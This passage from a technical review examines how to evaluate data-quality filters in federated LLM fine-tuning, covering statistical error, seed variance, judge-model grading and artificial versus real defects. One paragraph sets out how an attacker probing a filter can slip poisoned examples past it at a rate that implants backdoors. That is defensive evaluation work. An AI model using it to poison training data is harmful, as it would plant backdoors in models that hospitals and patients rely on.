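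Zhao and colleagues report a gap of 0.015 between CLUES and no filter in their multilingual test with Mistral, which equals three marks over 200 answers. If each answer is graded pass or fail, detecting a gap of that size at two standard errors would take about 8,900 questions per model.

Testing both models on the same questions helps because many questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose one model scores 0.05 higher, and the two disagree on only 20 of 200 questions, with the better model right on 15 and the other right on 5. The standard error of the difference is

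√[(20/200 − 0.05²)/200] = 0.022

With pairing, the gap is 2.3 standard errors instead of one. But if answers are marked only pass or fail, pairing isn't enough to make the three-mark gap convincing, even if the filter changed only three answers and improved them all. When two equally good models differ on three answers, all three differences favor the same model one time in four.

Averaging the scores of several sampled answers to each question reduces another source of noise, the randomness in the model's answers. For a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a paired comparison without this averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

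Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a hospital writes five questions about each of 40 patients and a model gets either all five right or all five wrong for each patient, the test has only 40 independent results, and its standard error can reach 0.079. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found real tests in which accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error.

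These calculations treat the trained models as fixed. Retraining with a different random seed changes the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, which gives a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe this way and found that training variance was roughly twice the variance that the usual error bar captures. In the fine-tuning safety study, one small model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

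If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.02 and each method gets R runs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(0.022² + 2 × 0.02²/R)

With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 0.036, so the gap of 0.05 falls to 1.4 standard errors. With five runs each, it returns to about 2. Three runs may not be enough, as *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) acknowledges about its own results. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) used three seeds on a small Llama model and could not distinguish three federated methods on standard benchmarks.

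An easy check is to train the model twice on the unfiltered data and compare the two results as if one came from filtered data. If they differ by as much as the filter's gain, the gain is not yet evidence that the filter helped. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model.

### Two grades for nearly the same model

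The 2024 twenty-participant study and CLUES have nearly the same medical setup but very different grades. For Llama 2 7B without a filter, Zhao and colleagues report a GPT-4 grade of 0.411 in the earlier study and 0.095 in CLUES.

The difference is almost eight standard errors, too large to result from drawing different sets of 200 questions from the same pool. The exam accuracies of the two unfiltered models were much closer, at 0.348 and 0.311. The earlier study took its test questions only from the flashcards, while CLUES may have used both collections. The two studies could also have used different versions of GPT-4 or given it different instructions. Both papers describe the grading scale in the same words, which doesn't help identify the cause.

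The clean-data baseline's lead over the unfiltered model also shrank, from 0.044 in the earlier study (about nine marks) to 0.004 in CLUES (less than one mark), so subtracting a constant would not make the grades comparable. The two studies' grades are probably on different scales, so CLUES's grade of 0.210 doesn't mean it was half as good as the probability ratio, which scored 0.420 in 2024.

The safest use of a model judge is to compare answers that it grades together, with the same instructions and no labels showing which model wrote them. The operator should record the judge's exact version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for models in general, or stating that the provider offers no fixed version. Grading some answers twice would measure how consistent the judge is.

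Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, so doctors should grade a sample too. Suppose they find that the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time would then score 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. If filtering makes the answers sound more confident and the judge passes 25% of the wrong ones as a result, the score rises to 0.445 even though the model is still right only 30% of the time. The sample should therefore include answers from every model in the comparison.

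### From artificial defects to real ones

Du and colleagues' experiments show that selection methods that work on artificial defects may not help on real data. DataInf and NUGGETS both beat no filtering on half-swapped medical data, but neither did on the real conversations in Fed-WildChat. Their deficit there was only 0.03 on a ten-point scale, too small to prove that filtering did harm. Du and colleagues suggest that gradients are hard to use on real data and that a fixed validation set can't represent such varied conversations.

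Artificial defects are also easier to detect than real ones. A score for how well an answer fits its question directly measures the damage done by swapping answers, and the damaged examples are much worse than the rest, whereas real records range from excellent to poor. A filter also looks better when a large share of the data is bad, because false alarms matter more when bad examples are rare, as in the toxicology example.

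A realistic test would need several things that the published ones mostly lack:

- Naturally messy data, with doctors reading a random sample from each hospital to find out what is actually wrong.
- Hospitals that differ in size, subject, language and share of bad data, including one whose records are unusual but correct.
- Subtle factual errors, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg in an otherwise perfect answer.
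- Attackers who know the filter and its cut-off and keep rewriting examples until they pass.

An attacker who can test examples against the filter before submitting them can change the result completely. If the filter stops 99% of poisoned examples, an attacker who writes 2,000 will find about 20 that pass. For a hospital with 1,000 records, 20 examples is roughly 2%, the level at which backdoors began to appear in the ProtegoFed study.

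The tests should also use current models. The twenty-participant study and FedDQC used only Llama 2 7B, and CLUES added Mistral 7B, so the main tests of quality filters in collaborative training rely on models from 2023. Work on harmful data has used somewhat newer models. FedDetox used Qwen2.5, Safe-FedLLM used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and ProtegoFed tested both older and newer models. LOOM also used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but with a single data owner. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) applied federated training to Qwen3.5 to extract clinical information and reported intervals around its scores, but did not test a filter.

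The age of the models matters because results don't always carry over from older models to newer ones. Nayak and colleagues found that gradient similarity predicted task performance less consistently in newer models than in Llama 2 7B.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital loses nearly all its data | The cut-off is wrong for its language or subject, or its data really are bad | Have its staff read 50 rejected examples |
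| A hospital rejects nothing | The filter isn't running, or the hospital is dishonest | Ask it to run the filter on examples with planted defects |
| Task scores rise while refusals weaken | The filter drops refusals because they resemble stock answers, or fine-tuning itself weakens safety | Count refusals before and after filtering, and test the unfiltered model |
| The judge's grade rises but exam accuracy falls | Answers changed in style or length, or no longer name an option | Compare lengths and count unusable answers |
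| Precision is high but the model doesn't improve | The filter keeps easy or repetitive examples, or the defects did little harm | Measure coverage and train the clean-data baseline |
| The filtered model far outscores the clean-data baseline | Noise, unequal training budgets or inconsistent grading | Repeat both runs and grade them together |
| The share of accepted examples jumps between scorings | The model's scores have shifted under a fixed cut-off | Score the same trusted examples each time |

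A hospital that loses nearly all its data in the selection deserves attention first, because the average score may barely change even if the model gets much worse on that hospital's questions. If those questions make up 2% of the test set and accuracy on them falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the overall score drops by only 0.01.
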